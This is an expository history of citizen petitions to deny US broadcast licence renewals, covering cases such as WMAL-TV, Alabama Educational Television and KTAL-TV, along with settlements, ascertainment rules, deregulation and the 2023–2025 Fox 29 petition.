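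The FCC was reluctant to take away a station's licence even for fraud. WIFE, a radio station in Indianapolis, cheated advertisers out of more than $6,000 while it was on a one-year probationary licence, and in 1969 the FCC gave it another short renewal by four votes to three. The owner lost all its stations only in 1975, after further charges. A group that complained about a station's neglect of its audience was therefore asking for a penalty that the FCC had hesitated to impose for fraud.

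### WMAL-TV and the meaning of a disputed fact

For three years after the 1969 WLBT ruling, the FCC was unsure how many petitions it could safely dismiss. It was waiting for the D.C. Circuit to decide a test case about WMAL-TV in Washington, which the publisher of the *Evening Star* newspaper owned. Sixteen Black community leaders, including Marion Barry and Walter Fauntroy, had filed a petition against the station in September 1969, and nobody disputed their standing.

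The petitioners accused WMAL-TV of failing to consult the Black community about its needs, misleading the FCC about that consultation, neglecting Black viewers and discriminating in employment. They also argued that one company controlled too much of the city's media. The station had claimed a "close personal association" with a list of community leaders, and eight people on the list swore that the claim was wrong. The FCC's *In Re Application of The Evening Star Broadcasting Co* (1971) sets out the station's replies, which mostly cite occasions when its reporters had interviewed those people or put them on the air. Fauntroy, for example, had appealed on WMAL-TV for an end to the 1968 riots. The petitioners answered that being interviewed for a news story was not the same as being asked what the community needed.

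In May 1970 the station amended its application with a new survey of 104 community leaders. The FCC refused to strike the amendment and renewed the licence in February 1971 without a hearing.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the renewal in June 1972. It agreed that the station's first survey had probably been "halfhearted", but found that the amendment had fixed this. The station's description of its contacts was perhaps careless, but the FCC could reasonably find no intent to deceive. The petitioners and the FCC agreed on which programmes the station had shown but not on whether they were good enough, and the judges did not think a hearing would help to settle that. The court also found the petitioners' criticisms too general compared with the WLBT petition, which was supported by a week of monitored broadcasts and a long history of complaints.

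Under this reasoning, if later petitioners relied on public records, the station could accept the figures and say that no facts were in dispute. If they alleged something the records did not show, they had to prove it in detail without access to the station's files. A petition was most likely to succeed if somebody had witnessed specific misconduct and the station denied it. WLBT had been that kind of case, but a station that neglected part of its audience might leave no such evidence.

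The ruling on employment was just as hard to use. About 7 per cent of WMAL-TV's staff were Black, in a city that was 70 per cent Black and a metropolitan area that was 24 per cent Black. The court used the metropolitan figure and held that the station was within a "zone of reasonableness", which the FCC never officially defined. Bowie and Whitehead describe a later case from San Antonio, Texas, where Mexican Americans made up 48 per cent of the population and 12 per cent of a station's staff, and the FCC again refused a hearing. In March 1977 the Commission told its staff to review the equal-employment programme of any station whose share of minority or female employees was less than half their share of the local workforce. Both stations would have failed that test if it were applied to the population figures.

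The petitioners asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It refused on September 1, 1972, a month before the disputed licence term ended. Although the FCC had rejected every request the petitioners made, the court told them it regarded the case as "successful public intervention" because they had forced WMAL-TV to consult the community properly. It also warned that a station which repeatedly waited for a petition before doing its duty could expect a hearing. In partial support of the court's view, Bowie and Whitehead report that by the time the case reached the court, the station's share of Black employees had tripled to almost 21 per cent.

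More than 100 petitions were pending at the FCC in mid-1972. Its officials had expected to hold hearings on most of them if they lost the WMAL-TV case. They won, and according to Cole and Oettinger, the general counsel concluded that the ruling gave the Commission "substantial" leeway, which it then used. For example, when one group complained that a station ran all its informational programmes between six and nine on Sunday mornings, the FCC replied that nobody had shown that such programmes were ineffective at those hours.

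The Albuquerque petition against KOB-TV shows how much depended on the staff. The lawyer who read the file drafted an order for a hearing, citing the court's statement in the WMAL-TV case that a station may not "flatly ignore" a strongly expressed need. Senior officials had the order rewritten as a dismissal, which quoted the same part of the opinion. The commissioners approved the dismissal in 1974 without discussion and did not know about the first draft.

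On appeal, a more experienced lawyer, Tracy Westen, used the station's own application to calculate that it had given at most 0.05 per cent of a year's airtime, or about four hours, to the problems of 40 per cent of its audience. The judges were "troubled" but said the argument should have been in the original petition. Richard Shiben, who ran the FCC's renewal division, later told Cole that there would have been a hearing if Westen had written that petition.

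### Alabama Educational Television

The only broadcaster that lost its licences was a state agency, the Alabama Educational Television Commission. By 1970 it had eight public stations and a permit to build a ninth. The University of Alabama had handled the agency's relationship with the national educational network until July 1969. The agency then took over and dropped several programmes made for Black audiences, including "Black Journal" and "Soul". It said the network programmes it rejected contained lewd or obscene material.

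Early in 1970 the university's faculty senate, about sixty other people and a number of individual viewers complained to the FCC. In reply the agency listed 217 hours of what it called integrated programming over seven months (FCC, *In Re Applications of The Alabama Educational Television Commission*, 1972). Of those hours, 155 were "Sesame Street". Critics calculated that Black adults had appeared in less than 3 per cent of the broadcast time, in a state where about 30 per cent of the people were Black. The FCC decided that choosing programmes was a matter of the licensee's taste or judgment, and renewed the licences by four votes to three.

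A month later Steven Suitts, Linda Edwards and Eugene Farrell asked the Commission to reconsider. Suitts and Edwards had been students at the university, and Farrell was a Catholic priest in Birmingham. The decade's one successful petition to deny was therefore, strictly speaking, a petition for reconsideration, filed after the renewal by people who had complained earlier. Two representatives of national Black media organisations filed a similar request, but the FCC dismissed it because they could have taken part before the decision and had not.

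The FCC ordered a hearing in February 1972, after the petitioners' lawyers had asked the D.C. Circuit to make it act. The judge who heard the evidence recommended renewal. Northrop, in *Teaching Educational TV a lesson!* (1975), reports that the judge found discrimination but no malice. The commissioners disagreed and refused renewal by four votes to two, in a decision released in January 1975. They admitted they had no evidence of a direct order to discriminate, but drew "a compelling inference" of a discriminatory policy from the programming as a whole. They also held that the licensee had "failed to sustain its burden" of showing that it served all of Alabama's citizens. That burden, which the Commission had put on the petitioners in the WLBT hearing, was decisive in this case.

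The refusal did little to change who ran the stations. The FCC let the agency keep broadcasting and apply for the same licences again, because its recent improvements showed that it could "change its ways". The board's membership had changed by then, and according to Cole and Oettinger the petitioners did not want to punish the new members. In a 2010 application to the FCC, the agency still described itself as the licensee of nine public stations.

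Much else had changed during the case. The petitioners had counted two Black employees, a janitor and a part-time clerk. By 1975 the staff of 53 included six full-time Black employees, one of them the chief engineer at the Montgomery studio. The agency had surveyed Black viewers and opened a production centre at a largely Black university, and the governor had appointed a Black college president to the agency's board. The agency's general manager told Northrop that he supposed the challenge had helped to bring change. Many Alabamians, including a US senator, saw only that Washington was punishing the state for faults it had already corrected.

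### Delay and cost

A 1973 study cited by Cole and Oettinger found that petitions resolved between June 1969 and January 1973 had taken 18 months on average, and that the FCC had denied all but one. The average covers only finished cases, so it leaves out the slowest. By early 1974, more than 200 petitions were waiting. Some were over three years old, and the stations' licenses were already due for renewal again. The FCC forgot or mislaid one case from Madison, Wisconsin, for more than a year and took over five years to deny it. Public interest lawyers spoke of the "disappearing client", who enthusiastically filed a petition and then lost heart.

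In 1975 the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, added lawyers and set aside a regular "petition-to-deny day". At least one lawyer for petitioners welcomed the idea, hoping the commissioners would debate which practices they found unacceptable. On the first day, in May, the commissioners rejected a petition before the petitioning group's deadline to reply. After embarrassing publicity, they agreed to consider only finished drafts. In October they discussed 21 petitions against 31 stations and ordered no hearings. The backlog fell from 215 petitions in January 1975 to 60 in February 1976 and 26 in May 1977.

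A hearing could take even longer, though few cases were as bad as that of the radio station KAYE. In 1969 a committee of 69 residents of Puyallup, Washington, petitioned against the station, which they accused of unfair attacks on the air. The FCC ordered a hearing in 1970, and its judge recommended against renewing the licence a year later, but the station won a second hearing. That hearing collapsed when the judge ordered the station's lawyer out of the room and the lawyer read a prepared statement calling the judge's mind "a cesspool of filth". The FCC then held another hearing on whether the lawyer could continue to represent the station. By June 1977, eight years after its licence had run out, the station was still on the air under a new name, and the residents had no result even though they had persuaded the FCC's own judge.

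The cost figures come mostly from broadcasters. WMAL claimed it spent $400,000 defending its 1969 renewal, which was many times the average. Albert Kramer, a lawyer sympathetic to petitioners, accepted that a petition might cost a small station $50,000 even without a hearing. GAO cites press estimates of $100,000 to $1.5 million for cases before the Commission or the courts. Citizen groups replied that stations could write off many of these expenses, and one Washington lawyer admitted to Cole that firms dressed up their filings to impress clients and intimidate the public. Still, petitions were expensive enough for stations to give petitioners influence over them, even though the FCC would probably dismiss the case.

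### Who should investigate?

Broadcasters said groups were abusing this influence. One lawyer told Cole that a self-described citizens' representative had offered to drop a petition against a San Francisco station for a pair of alligator shoes. Another showed him petitions from two cities that were identical because the petitioners had forgotten to change the city's name. In Omaha, Nebraska, the FCC found that a group had made nearly the same allegations, in the same words, against several stations and had offered no outside evidence of discrimination. In 1977 the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's main trade body, asked the FCC to make petitioners disclose their membership, officers and funding. This was reasonable to ask of groups that claimed to speak for a community.

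The free-speech objection was more serious. The Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973), a White House office, argued that a broadcaster that fears losing its licence will try to please the government instead of the audience throughout the three-year licence term. It proposed five-year licences and a ban on programming quotas. Wiley similarly predicted in 1972 that constant challenges would make stations cautious and their programmes bland.

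This objection is strong when a group asks the FCC to judge whether programmes are good enough, and the D.C. Circuit had also warned against turning the Commission into a censor. It is much weaker against complaints about hiring, which were the most common kind according to GAO. Yet by May 1977 the FCC had never ordered a renewal hearing on employment alone.

Benjamin Hooks, the FCC's first Black commissioner, disagreed with his colleagues about how to treat weak petitions. Shiben thought the FCC should act "like a judge" between broadcasters and citizens. Hooks argued in dissents in 1972 and 1974 that a badly drafted petition might disqualify the petitioners from the case, but that the Commission still had to find out whether the station had done wrong. "We do not license complainants," he wrote. He also asked the staff why they told him what a station "did" but only what petitioners "allege".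 He wanted the FCC to investigate before it decided, but he was not eager to take licences away, and in another case he called refusal "a draconian measure".

His argument answers the complaint about copied petitions better than the complaint about cost. Two identical petitions may both be true, and the FCC could often check whether they were. Bowie and Whitehead used its published employment data for 1975 to find 378 broadcasters and group owners with at least ten full-time staff and no minority full-timers, in areas where minorities made up 5 per cent or more of the population. The Commission could have identified these employers without a petition. But its renewal lawyers were trying to clear a backlog, and Shiben told them they were processing a petition, "not a renewal application". The lawyers took this to mean they should ignore any problem the petitioner had not mentioned.

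GAO suggested that the FCC could investigate more cheaply by choosing stations at random and inspecting them in the field. A sample of 385 stations would be enough to estimate the industry's compliance rate to within five percentage points. GAO also proposed licences with no expiry date, which the public could ask the FCC to revoke at any time, with the burden of proof normally on the station.

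## Agreements with stations and required consultation of communities

A station facing a petition to deny would probably keep its licence, but often had good reason to settle. In a citizen agreement, a broadcaster promised a local group that it would change its hiring, programmes or other practices, and in return the group withdrew its petition or agreed not to file one. Many more stations made such agreements than lost their licences over viewers' objections.

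### Why settle a case you expect to win?

Few petitions led to a hearing, but even one that failed without a hearing could cost a small station $50,000. The press estimated that a contested case cost between $100,000 and $1.5 million. With a 5.6 per cent chance of one, the expected cost was about $5,600 to $84,000, so a small station could have more reason to worry about the cost of exchanging filings. These rough figures explain why hiring a reporter or starting a monthly discussion programme could look cheap.

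The licence was also valuable. GAO noted that stations often sold for well above the value of their tangible assets because buyers were confident of renewal. It was therefore worth paying something to avoid even a remote chance of losing the licence. Delay could hurt more when a company was selling a station, because the FCC had to approve the transfer and a petition could hold up the sale after the two sides had agreed a price.

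An FCC official told GAO that groups quite often filed a petition over one issue, such as a failure to consult the community, and then negotiated for something else, such as particular programmes.

### KTAL-TV in Texarkana

The first agreement of this kind to come before the FCC concerned KTAL-TV, a station licensed to Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. In January 1969 twelve local associations, including churches, Black fraternities and the NAACP, petitioned the FCC not to renew its license and submitted a list of about 7,000 supporters. The Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, which had led the WLBT case, helped them prepare the petition. The local Junior Chamber of Commerce complained separately.

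According to the FCC's *In Re Application of KCMC, Inc., Texarkana, Tex* (1969), KTAL's survey of community needs did not appear to include any Black leaders from Texarkana, although about 26 per cent of the city's people were Black. The station also no longer seemed to focus on the city. It kept its colour equipment at its second studio in Shreveport, Louisiana, where it had nearly ten times as many staff as in Texarkana, and residents found it hard to reach anyone by telephone.

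The station and the petitioners signed an agreement on June 8, 1969. KTAL adopted a 13-point statement of policy, which it had to read out in prime time and file with the FCC. It promised to:

- employ at least two full-time Black reporters, one in each city, who would appear regularly on camera;
- put a colour camera in Texarkana and advertise a toll-free telephone line to Shreveport;
- broadcast at least half an hour a month about poverty, including how poor people could obtain the services they were entitled to;
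- invite ministers of all races onto its religious programmes;
- consult any substantial group before dropping a network programme of particular interest to it;
- send an employee with authority to act to a monthly meeting with a committee chosen by the petitioners.

The station also agreed to use courtesy titles for all women, whatever their race. Some of these promises were easy to check, but others, such as "adequate coverage" of the state capitals, were vague enough to argue over.

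KTAL agreed that any material departure from the statement would count as a failure to operate as its licence required, but the last point let the station change course if it first consulted the groups affected and gave the FCC its reasons. In return, the petitioners asked the FCC to ignore their petition and renew the licence for a full term.

The FCC renewed KTAL's licence until August 1971 and warned that it would examine the station's performance carefully at the end of the term. It said that this kind of cooperation should improve local service more than strict guidelines from Washington would. The agreement is good evidence of what organised viewers could get a station to promise, but not of how many of those promises KTAL kept.

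Two commissioners had doubts even as they voted for renewal. Nicholas Johnson, who had dissented in the WLBT case, called his vote "an experimental gesture". He thought the FCC should not automatically grant a licence just because one group of protesters had for some reason dropped its objections. H. Rex Lee pointed to the petitioners' complaint about concentrated media ownership, which the settlement's promise of better programmes did not address. The family that owned KTAL also owned both of Texarkana's newspapers and two radio stations there, and its three stations took about 80 per cent of the city's broadcast revenue.

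KTAL's petitioners had a stronger case than most later groups, which often bargained with much weaker ones. Lee wrote that their charges had raised substantial and material questions of fact, which is the test for a hearing. Kenneth Cox, another commissioner, also thought the FCC would probably have ordered one.

### A promise of money from Capital Cities

Capital Cities Broadcasting settled with local groups in 1971 while buying stations from Triangle Publications. It promised to spend $1 million over three years on programmes about minority communities in Philadelphia, New Haven and Fresno, an average of about $111,000 per station per year.

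A spending promise is easier to audit than a promise to cover an issue adequately, but the amount spent is little evidence of whether the programmes were good or whether anybody watched them. Unlike KTAL's viewers, the groups were dealing with a buyer that had no record in those cities to defend and was in a hurry to complete its purchase. After the sale, they lost that advantage and had to wait for the next renewal.

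### Who pays the petitioners' lawyers?

The Texarkana case had cost the church $15,137.11 in lawyers' fees, travel, telephone calls and other expenses. KTAL was willing to reimburse the church if the FCC did not object. The church had said it would not let money prevent an agreement, and the two sides left the question of reimbursement until after the FCC had approved the rest of the agreement.

In the FCC's *In Re* (1970), the Commission voted four to three against letting the station pay the group's expenses, and ruled that no petitioner could ever receive such a payment. The majority feared that "opportunists" would file weak petitions to collect inflated fees, and that a group might accept smaller improvements for the audience if the station paid its bills. It added that many other groups had settled in the previous six months without asking for expenses, some 40 by Cox's account.

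Cox dissented angrily. The FCC had recently let NBC pay more than $100,000 to a business group that had challenged NBC's Los Angeles licence for private gain, and the public had gained nothing from the settlement. He called the talk of professional troublemakers "sheer rot" when applied to the church, and pointed out that without the money the church would have less to spend on helping the next town. The FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, took the risk of abuse more seriously, but thought the Commission could manage it by checking that a group was responsible, had raised substantial issues, had won solid results and had documented its costs.

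The D.C. Circuit overturned the ban in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1972). Chief Judge Bazelon held that a station could voluntarily repay a genuine public group's "legitimate and prudent" expenses if the settlement itself served the public interest. The FCC could still examine the bills.

This did not quite solve the problem for Citizens Communications Center, the public-interest law firm. The tax authorities ruled in March 1978 that the firm would endanger its charitable status if it took such money without the FCC's express approval. By then the FCC was accepting agreements without approving them, so the firm had to leave payments from six settlements in escrow. The FCC's *In re Petitions for Special Relief of Citizens Communications Center* (1979) approved them. The payments ranged from $1,975 to $50,000 and totaled about $118,600, which is modest beside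 what broadcasters said a single contested case could cost them.

The Commission tightened the rules again in 1989 and 1990. Under these limits, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Threats to file petitions to deny or informal objections* (2018), a group can receive no more than its legitimate and prudent expenses for withdrawing a petition or a threat to file one. The parties must swear to the terms, including any oral ones. The rules also generally prevent petitioners from taking paid work to carry out what the station has promised, so that a group can't, for example, demand a training programme and then be paid to run it.

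### The 1975 policy on agreements

The FCC also worried that stations might give away control of their programmes. In a 1973 agreement described by GAO, a broadcaster promised a petitioning group that it would hire a minority applicant whenever a full-time job became vacant and devote a fixed percentage of its locally produced programming to the problems of one racial minority. The Commission would not act on the group's request to withdraw its petition, because it thought the station might be giving up responsibilities that it could not legally delegate.

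Under a general policy the FCC adopted in 1975, stations did not have to negotiate with anyone and were supposed to reject proposals they thought contrary to the public interest. They did not have to submit their agreements to the FCC. The Commission reviewed a written agreement only if someone asked it to or the station included it in a renewal application, and it did not try to find out about oral ones. It looked mainly at whether the station had kept the final say over its programmes, which the parties usually ensured by adding a clause that said so.

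The policy gave groups considerable freedom. In 1978 the FCC struck out a term requiring a radio station to go silent for six hours before changing its format, but it allowed repayment of the group's expenses under the same agreement.

Commissioner James Quello thought even this amount of review went too far. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, Quello (1975) argued that if the FCC examined the merits of an agreement, it would become a party to it and have to enforce it. He also complained that the groups answered to nobody and that most viewers never learned what they had negotiated. He wanted stations to keep agreements in their public files and also print the text in local newspapers. His concern about publicity was reasonable. KTAL had to broadcast its promises, but a file at the station informs only the viewers who go and read it, and an oral agreement may leave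 them nothing to read.

### Extortion or remedy?

GAO surveyed the managers of 527 commercial stations, 202 in television and 325 in radio. Seventeen television managers and seven radio managers had made an agreement with a citizen group. Fourteen of these 24 said the agreement was definitely or probably necessary to avoid or resolve a petition. Six said a petition was not the reason, three were unsure and one did not answer.

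GAO estimated from these answers that between 37 and 82 commercial television stations (roughly 5 to 11 per cent) and between 44 and 268 radio stations had made at least one agreement. The true numbers may be higher, because managers moved often and a new one might not know about a predecessor's oral promise. Even the lowest estimates add up to about 80 stations with agreements. In contrast, only two broadcasters had lost their licences because of viewers' petitions by May 1977: Lamar Life, which lost WLBT after the D.C. Circuit's 1969 ruling, and the state agency in Alabama.

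The survey supports part of the broadcasters' complaint. Most of the managers who settled did so under pressure, and some groups used the pressure for aims that the FCC could not have ordered. In 1977, for example, a broadcaster agreed to fund scholarships for women in broadcasting and a non-profit service that would distribute information about women. It also promised that within four years it would end its joint ownership of a television station and a newspaper in the same city. The FCC then cancelled a hearing it had ordered. It had already wanted to reduce such joint ownership, and the settlement achieved this without the expense of a trial.

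Who benefits from a settlement is a better test of extortion than whether there was pressure, since pressure is part of any legal settlement. Paying petitioners more than their costs gives the audience nothing and encourages weak petitions. A new reporter or a colour camera benefits people who had no part in the negotiations. By this test, the Texarkana agreement was a proper and fairly cheap remedy, but the alligator shoes reportedly demanded in San Francisco were not a proper one.

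Quello made a stronger objection than extortion when he argued that a small, loud group could use an agreement to outweigh the rest of the audience. The groups that bargained were organised and unelected, but so were the advertisers and business leaders whom a station already listened to. In Texarkana, the station had left Black residents out of its consultations before they petitioned, so their agreement brought more of the audience into the process.

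### Jobs and programmes

The clearest changes were at individual stations that faced a challenge. Black employment rose sharply at WMAL-TV and Alabama's public stations while their cases were pending. Most of the six settlements for which the FCC approved payments in 1978 contained similar promises about minority hiring, local programmes and consultation.

The effect of petitions on the industry as a whole is much harder to determine. In *Window Dressing on the Set* (1977), the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that investigates discrimination, found that television stations had listed many women and members of minorities in senior job categories on the forms they sent to the FCC, although these employees often had little authority over what the station did. White men still held most of the decision-making jobs. In its 1979 update, the Commission found little improvement. These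 findings are a reason not to rely on the stations' own totals, since a station could answer a complaint about its hiring by changing job titles.

Licence challenges also changed programmes, according to a *Consumer Reports* passage that Guimary (1975) quotes approvingly in *Citizens' Groups and Broadcasting*. The magazine wrote that the challenges had "without question" led to more local news, public affairs and minority talent in most large cities, though the passage gave no measurements. It reported the greatest change where rivals had applied for a station's channel, but a commercial rival with money and a plan for running the station was a different threat from a group of dissatisfied viewers.

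A proper test of the petitions' effect would compare stations that faced them with similar stations that did not, before and after the filing. Even that comparison would be difficult, because groups tended to choose stations with unusually poor records, which had the most room to improve. The FCC was also introducing its own employment rules at the time, and the civil rights movement was pushing every large employer in the same direction. Petitions probably deserve much of the credit for changes at a station soon after a challenge, particularly when the station had put those changes in writing. They also deserve some credit for making managers at other stations nervous, but no available figure shows how much.

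### The duty to ask

Ascertainment required every broadcaster to find out its community's problems, needs and interests, whether or not anyone had complained. The FCC set out the idea in 1960 but did not explain it very well. It wanted stations to identify problems such as bad roads and poor schools, but according to GAO, many thought it was asking what people liked to hear and reported that their communities needed more sport or more country and western music.

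Its 1971 primer, a set of detailed instructions, turned ascertainment into a procedure. In the six months before it applied for renewal, a station had to:

1. study the make-up of its city by race, income and other characteristics;
2. send managers to interview leaders from each significant part of the community;
3. survey a roughly random sample of the general public;
4. list all the serious problems that people had mentioned;
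5. choose which of them to cover and describe the programmes it proposed.

The FCC revised the system for renewals in 1976. Stations now had to consult people throughout the licence term. They also had to interview leaders in 20 fields, such as agriculture, labour and the environment, except any field they could show did not exist locally. Each year they put a list of up to ten problems in a public file, with examples of programmes they had already broadcast about them. This was useful because viewers could compare the list with what they had seen, whereas the 1971 lists had described only what a station intended to do. Stations in towns of 10,000 people or fewer, outside metropolitan areas, no longer had to document most of the process.

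Ascertainment gave community leaders a right to be consulted, but a station did not have to explain why it chose one problem and ignored another. The FCC would not question the programmes of a station that had followed the consultation steps, but it was stricter about the steps themselves. In one case, a complainant conceded that a station's list of problems was "probably fairly accurate", but the FCC still could not decide whether the consultation had been adequate, because the station had not shown that it knew who lived in its area.

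This made the process easy to satisfy on paper. A public-interest advocate told GAO that a station might hear complaints about car exhaust, write down "pollution", and count any programme about pollution as its response. GAO estimated that at least 152 of the 456 petitions and objections it counted included complaints about ascertainment or programming. Yet the FCC had refused to renew commercial licences partly for that reason in only one decision, which covered two radio stations in 1977.

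GAO also asked managers what they thought of the procedure:

| | Television managers | Radio managers |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately helpful in identifying problems | 60.4% | 37.5% |
| At least moderately effective in producing programmes that helped with them | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| FCC should regulate ascertainment | Nearly 56% | 38% |

The television figures are surprisingly favourable for a rule that some broadcasters called "hogwash", but they reflect opinions, and GAO did not measure whether the interviews changed what stations put on the air. One manager in a large city said that his station conducted about 200 formal interviews a year and had never learned of a problem it didn't already know about. He found that community groups came to the station on their own. This may be true of well-organised groups in a big city, but a manager can't easily notice the people who never get in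 touch.

Advocates for the public thought the FCC's formal ascertainment rule was needed because it made managers, many of whom came from elsewhere and soon moved on, meet minority groups they might otherwise avoid. They thought it also gave managers an excuse for these meetings if advertisers or neighbours disapproved. The managers' plans suggest that some contact would have disappeared without the rule. If the FCC abolished it, 93 per cent said they would keep up informal contacts, but only 68 per cent said they would formally interview the leaders of majority and minority groups, and about half said they would survey the public.

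### Why the FCC stopped requiring it

By the late 1970s, FCC staff were considering an experiment in which radio stations in selected markets would operate without the programming rules. GAO supported the experiment and wanted it to include markets of different sizes. It also recommended protecting the exempt stations from petitions about their programmes during the trial, because stations that feared petitions might keep holding formal interviews, and the experiment would then show nothing. If GAO was right, stations held the interviews largely because people outside the FCC could challenge them if they didn't.

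The FCC ended formal ascertainment for all commercial radio in 1981 and for commercial television in 1984. It reasoned that competition for audiences would make stations pay attention to their communities, and that the paperwork cost more than it was worth. The argument was stronger for radio, which had more than 7,500 commercial stations in 1979, than for television, which had 728. It was weakest for audiences that advertisers did not much want to reach, since a station could ignore them and still compete well.

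Stations no longer had to ask viewers about local problems, but they still had to cover local issues and list the programmes in which they had done so. A later FCC manual for the public included these lists, and any citizen agreements, among the contents of a station's public file, where viewers could look for evidence of this coverage.

### What scholars made of the reform movement

Chamberlin (1982), in *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow*, judged the FCC's efforts to promote programmes about public issues expensive and "generally ineffective". Chamberlin set ascertainment aside as a separate subject, but thought much of the analysis also applied to the FCC's other programming policies. It does apply to the lists and interviews required for ascertainment, since the Commission demanded a great deal of documentation and then seldom acted on it.

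Willard Rowland's *The Illusion of Fulfillment* (1982) was harder on the reformers, arguing that they had accepted a system of regulation that mainly protected commercial broadcasting, and had mistaken participation in its proceedings for a change in how it worked. The Texarkana settlement partly supports this. The petitioners won reporters and regular meetings, while one family kept the television station, two radio stations and both newspapers. But Rowland's standard is demanding. For a Black viewer who had never seen a Black reporter on the local news, the promised change was real, even if the owners stayed the same.

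Robert Horwitz's *The Irony of Regulatory Reform* (1989) examines how public participation affected regulation in broadcasting and several other industries. Regulated companies had long tolerated federal agencies that also protected them from competition. When public-interest groups won the right to take part, regulation became slower, more expensive and less predictable, which gave businesses more reason to want less of it. On this view, activists helped make way for deregulation by using the system as the courts had said they could. They were not the only cause. Economists had been criticizing the same agencies for years, and Congress had already begun to deregulate the airlines in 1978, an industry that had not faced viewer petitions like those in broadcasting.

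## The right to petition after deregulation: Fox 29 and the ABC renewals of 2026

Viewers can still petition the FCC to deny a station's licence. But since 1981 the Supreme Court, Congress and the FCC have removed many of the duties that earlier petitioners accused stations of neglecting. Groups on opposite political sides now file these petitions in disputes over what Fox and ABC broadcast.

### Fewer duties to enforce

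The Supreme Court narrowed what listeners could complain about in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981), a case that began with a classical-music station in New York. Through the 1970s the D.C. Circuit had required the FCC to consider the public interest when a station dropped an unusual format and enough listeners objected. The FCC wanted to leave formats to the market, and seven justices agreed that it could. Thurgood Marshall, the former NAACP lawyer whose appearance WLBT had allegedly cut off in 1955, dissented. He thought listeners needed some way to show that the market had failed in a particular case.

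The ruling did not affect standing. Classical-music listeners could still file a petition, but they had to find something else wrong with the station.

Other grounds for complaint disappeared too. The FCC had ended ascertainment by 1984. It abandoned the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, so a station that presented only one side of a racial controversy, as WLBT had, would no longer break a specific rule. In 2017 the Commission repealed the main studio rule, which had kept a station's production centre in or near the community it served. Texarkana's viewers had raised a similar concern in 1969, when they complained that their station was shifting toward Shreveport.

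An FCC (2026) notice to broadcasters sets out their remaining duties. Stations must publish lists of the local issues they have covered, give rival candidates equal opportunities, and avoid indecency, hoaxes and "news distortion", which roughly means deliberately falsifying or slanting the news. They must also serve the public interest, a duty the law leaves largely undefined.

The notice cites the WNCN case to support its statement that the FCC's role in judging broadcasters "has not faded". The case is an odd choice, since the Commission fought it to avoid judging formats, but citing it makes legal sense. The justices deferred to the FCC's own view of the public interest, and a later Commission may take a different view.

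Television licences also last longer. Terms rose from three years in the 1970s to five in 1981 and up to eight under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Viewers now have three chances in 24 years to oppose a station's renewal, down from eight.

The 1996 law also changed the test for renewal. The FCC must renew a licence if the station served the public interest during its last term and the licensee committed no serious violations and no pattern of smaller ones that amounted to abuse. Previously, a rival could apply for the same channel and the FCC would compare the two applicants. Now the FCC can consider rivals only after it has refused the existing licensee, so viewers challenging a renewal have lost the help of competitors.

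### What a petitioner must show now

Standing is easier for petitioners to establish than the rest of their case. In a 1980 order, the FCC accepted that regular viewers have standing to oppose a station's license renewal, and that an association has standing if one of its members does.

The petition must then allege specific facts that, on their face, would make renewal inconsistent with the 1996 standard. The test for a hearing is much the same as the one the WMAL-TV petitioners failed in 1972, but fewer kinds of misconduct now count. After a hearing, the FCC can refuse renewal or attach conditions. Extreme cases can still reach a hearing, as in 2016, when the FCC ordered one for a radio station whose dangerous contest had led to a contestant's death.

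The route to court is longer than it used to be. In the 1970s the commissioners voted on every petition. Now the staff of the FCC's Media Bureau can dismiss one, and the petitioner must ask the full Commission to review the dismissal before going to the D.C. Circuit. The commissioners must by law rule on that request, but they have no deadline, so they can delay an appeal for some time by not acting. In a separate dispute, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held on July 9 that it had no jurisdiction over a Media Bureau order while the commissioners had yet to rule on it. It also declined to force the FCC to act after a three-month delay, partly because another court's injunction already protected the challengers.

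### Fox 29

On July 3, 2023, the Media and Democracy Project, a volunteer-led group that describes itself as non-partisan, petitioned the FCC not to renew the license of WTXF (Fox 29) in Philadelphia. Members who regularly watched the station filed declarations to establish standing.

The main charge concerned false claims broadcast on Fox News that the voting-machine company Dominion had rigged the 2020 presidential election. Fox News is a cable channel and needs no FCC licence, but it has the same parent company as WTXF. The petition relied on the FCC's character policy, under which the Commission considers whether a licensee is truthful and reliable. The Commission normally counts misconduct outside broadcasting only after a court or another tribunal has ruled on it, unless the misconduct is bad enough to "shock the conscience".

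Dominion had sued Fox for defamation in Delaware, where the court found it "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the statements about Dominion was true. The judge left the question of Fox's intent for trial, but Fox settled first, reportedly for $787 million. The Media and Democracy Project's petition to the FCC therefore lacked a finding on intent, and a false statement made in good faith reveals little about anyone's character. The group asked the FCC to hold a hearing on whether Rupert and Lachlan Murdoch, who ran the parent company, had knowingly allowed the falsehoods. Its *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2026) cites evidence from the Delaware case that Fox feared losing pro-Trump viewers if it stopped airing them.

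The group had a serious argument about the owners but a weaker one about the station. The 1996 standard concerns the particular station's performance, and most of the evidence was about a cable channel.

In August 2023 the FCC opened a public docket and invited comments on the petition. This was unusual, because renewal disputes normally involve only the station and its challengers. Anyone could tell the Commission what they thought of Fox without swearing to any facts. The docket gave the case publicity, but whether the petition had raised a material question of fact did not depend on the number of comments.

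The Media Bureau denied the petition on January 16, 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. On the same day, FCC staff rejected three complaints from the Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, about ABC, CBS and NBC stations. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, defended all four decisions in one statement, saying they protected the First Amendment.

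Six days later, after Brendan Carr had become chairman, the staff reopened three of the four cases, although the complainant had not asked them to.

| Network | Complaint | What the complainant wanted | After January 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | False claims about the 2020 election on a sister cable channel | A hearing and denial of renewal | Stayed closed; request for review unanswered 17 months later |
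| ABC | Moderators fact-checked Trump in a 2024 debate | A public reprimand | Reopened January 22 |
| CBS | Two programmes showed different answers by Kamala Harris to one question | An investigation | Reopened January 22 |
| NBC | Harris appeared on "Saturday Night Live", allegedly without an equal offer to Trump | A fine | Reopened January 22 |

The three reopening orders gave the same reason, that the staff had ruled "prematurely based on an insufficient investigatory record". On February 18, 2025, the Media and Democracy Project asked the full Commission to review its own case. The group later wrote two letters urging the commissioners to act and received no answer.

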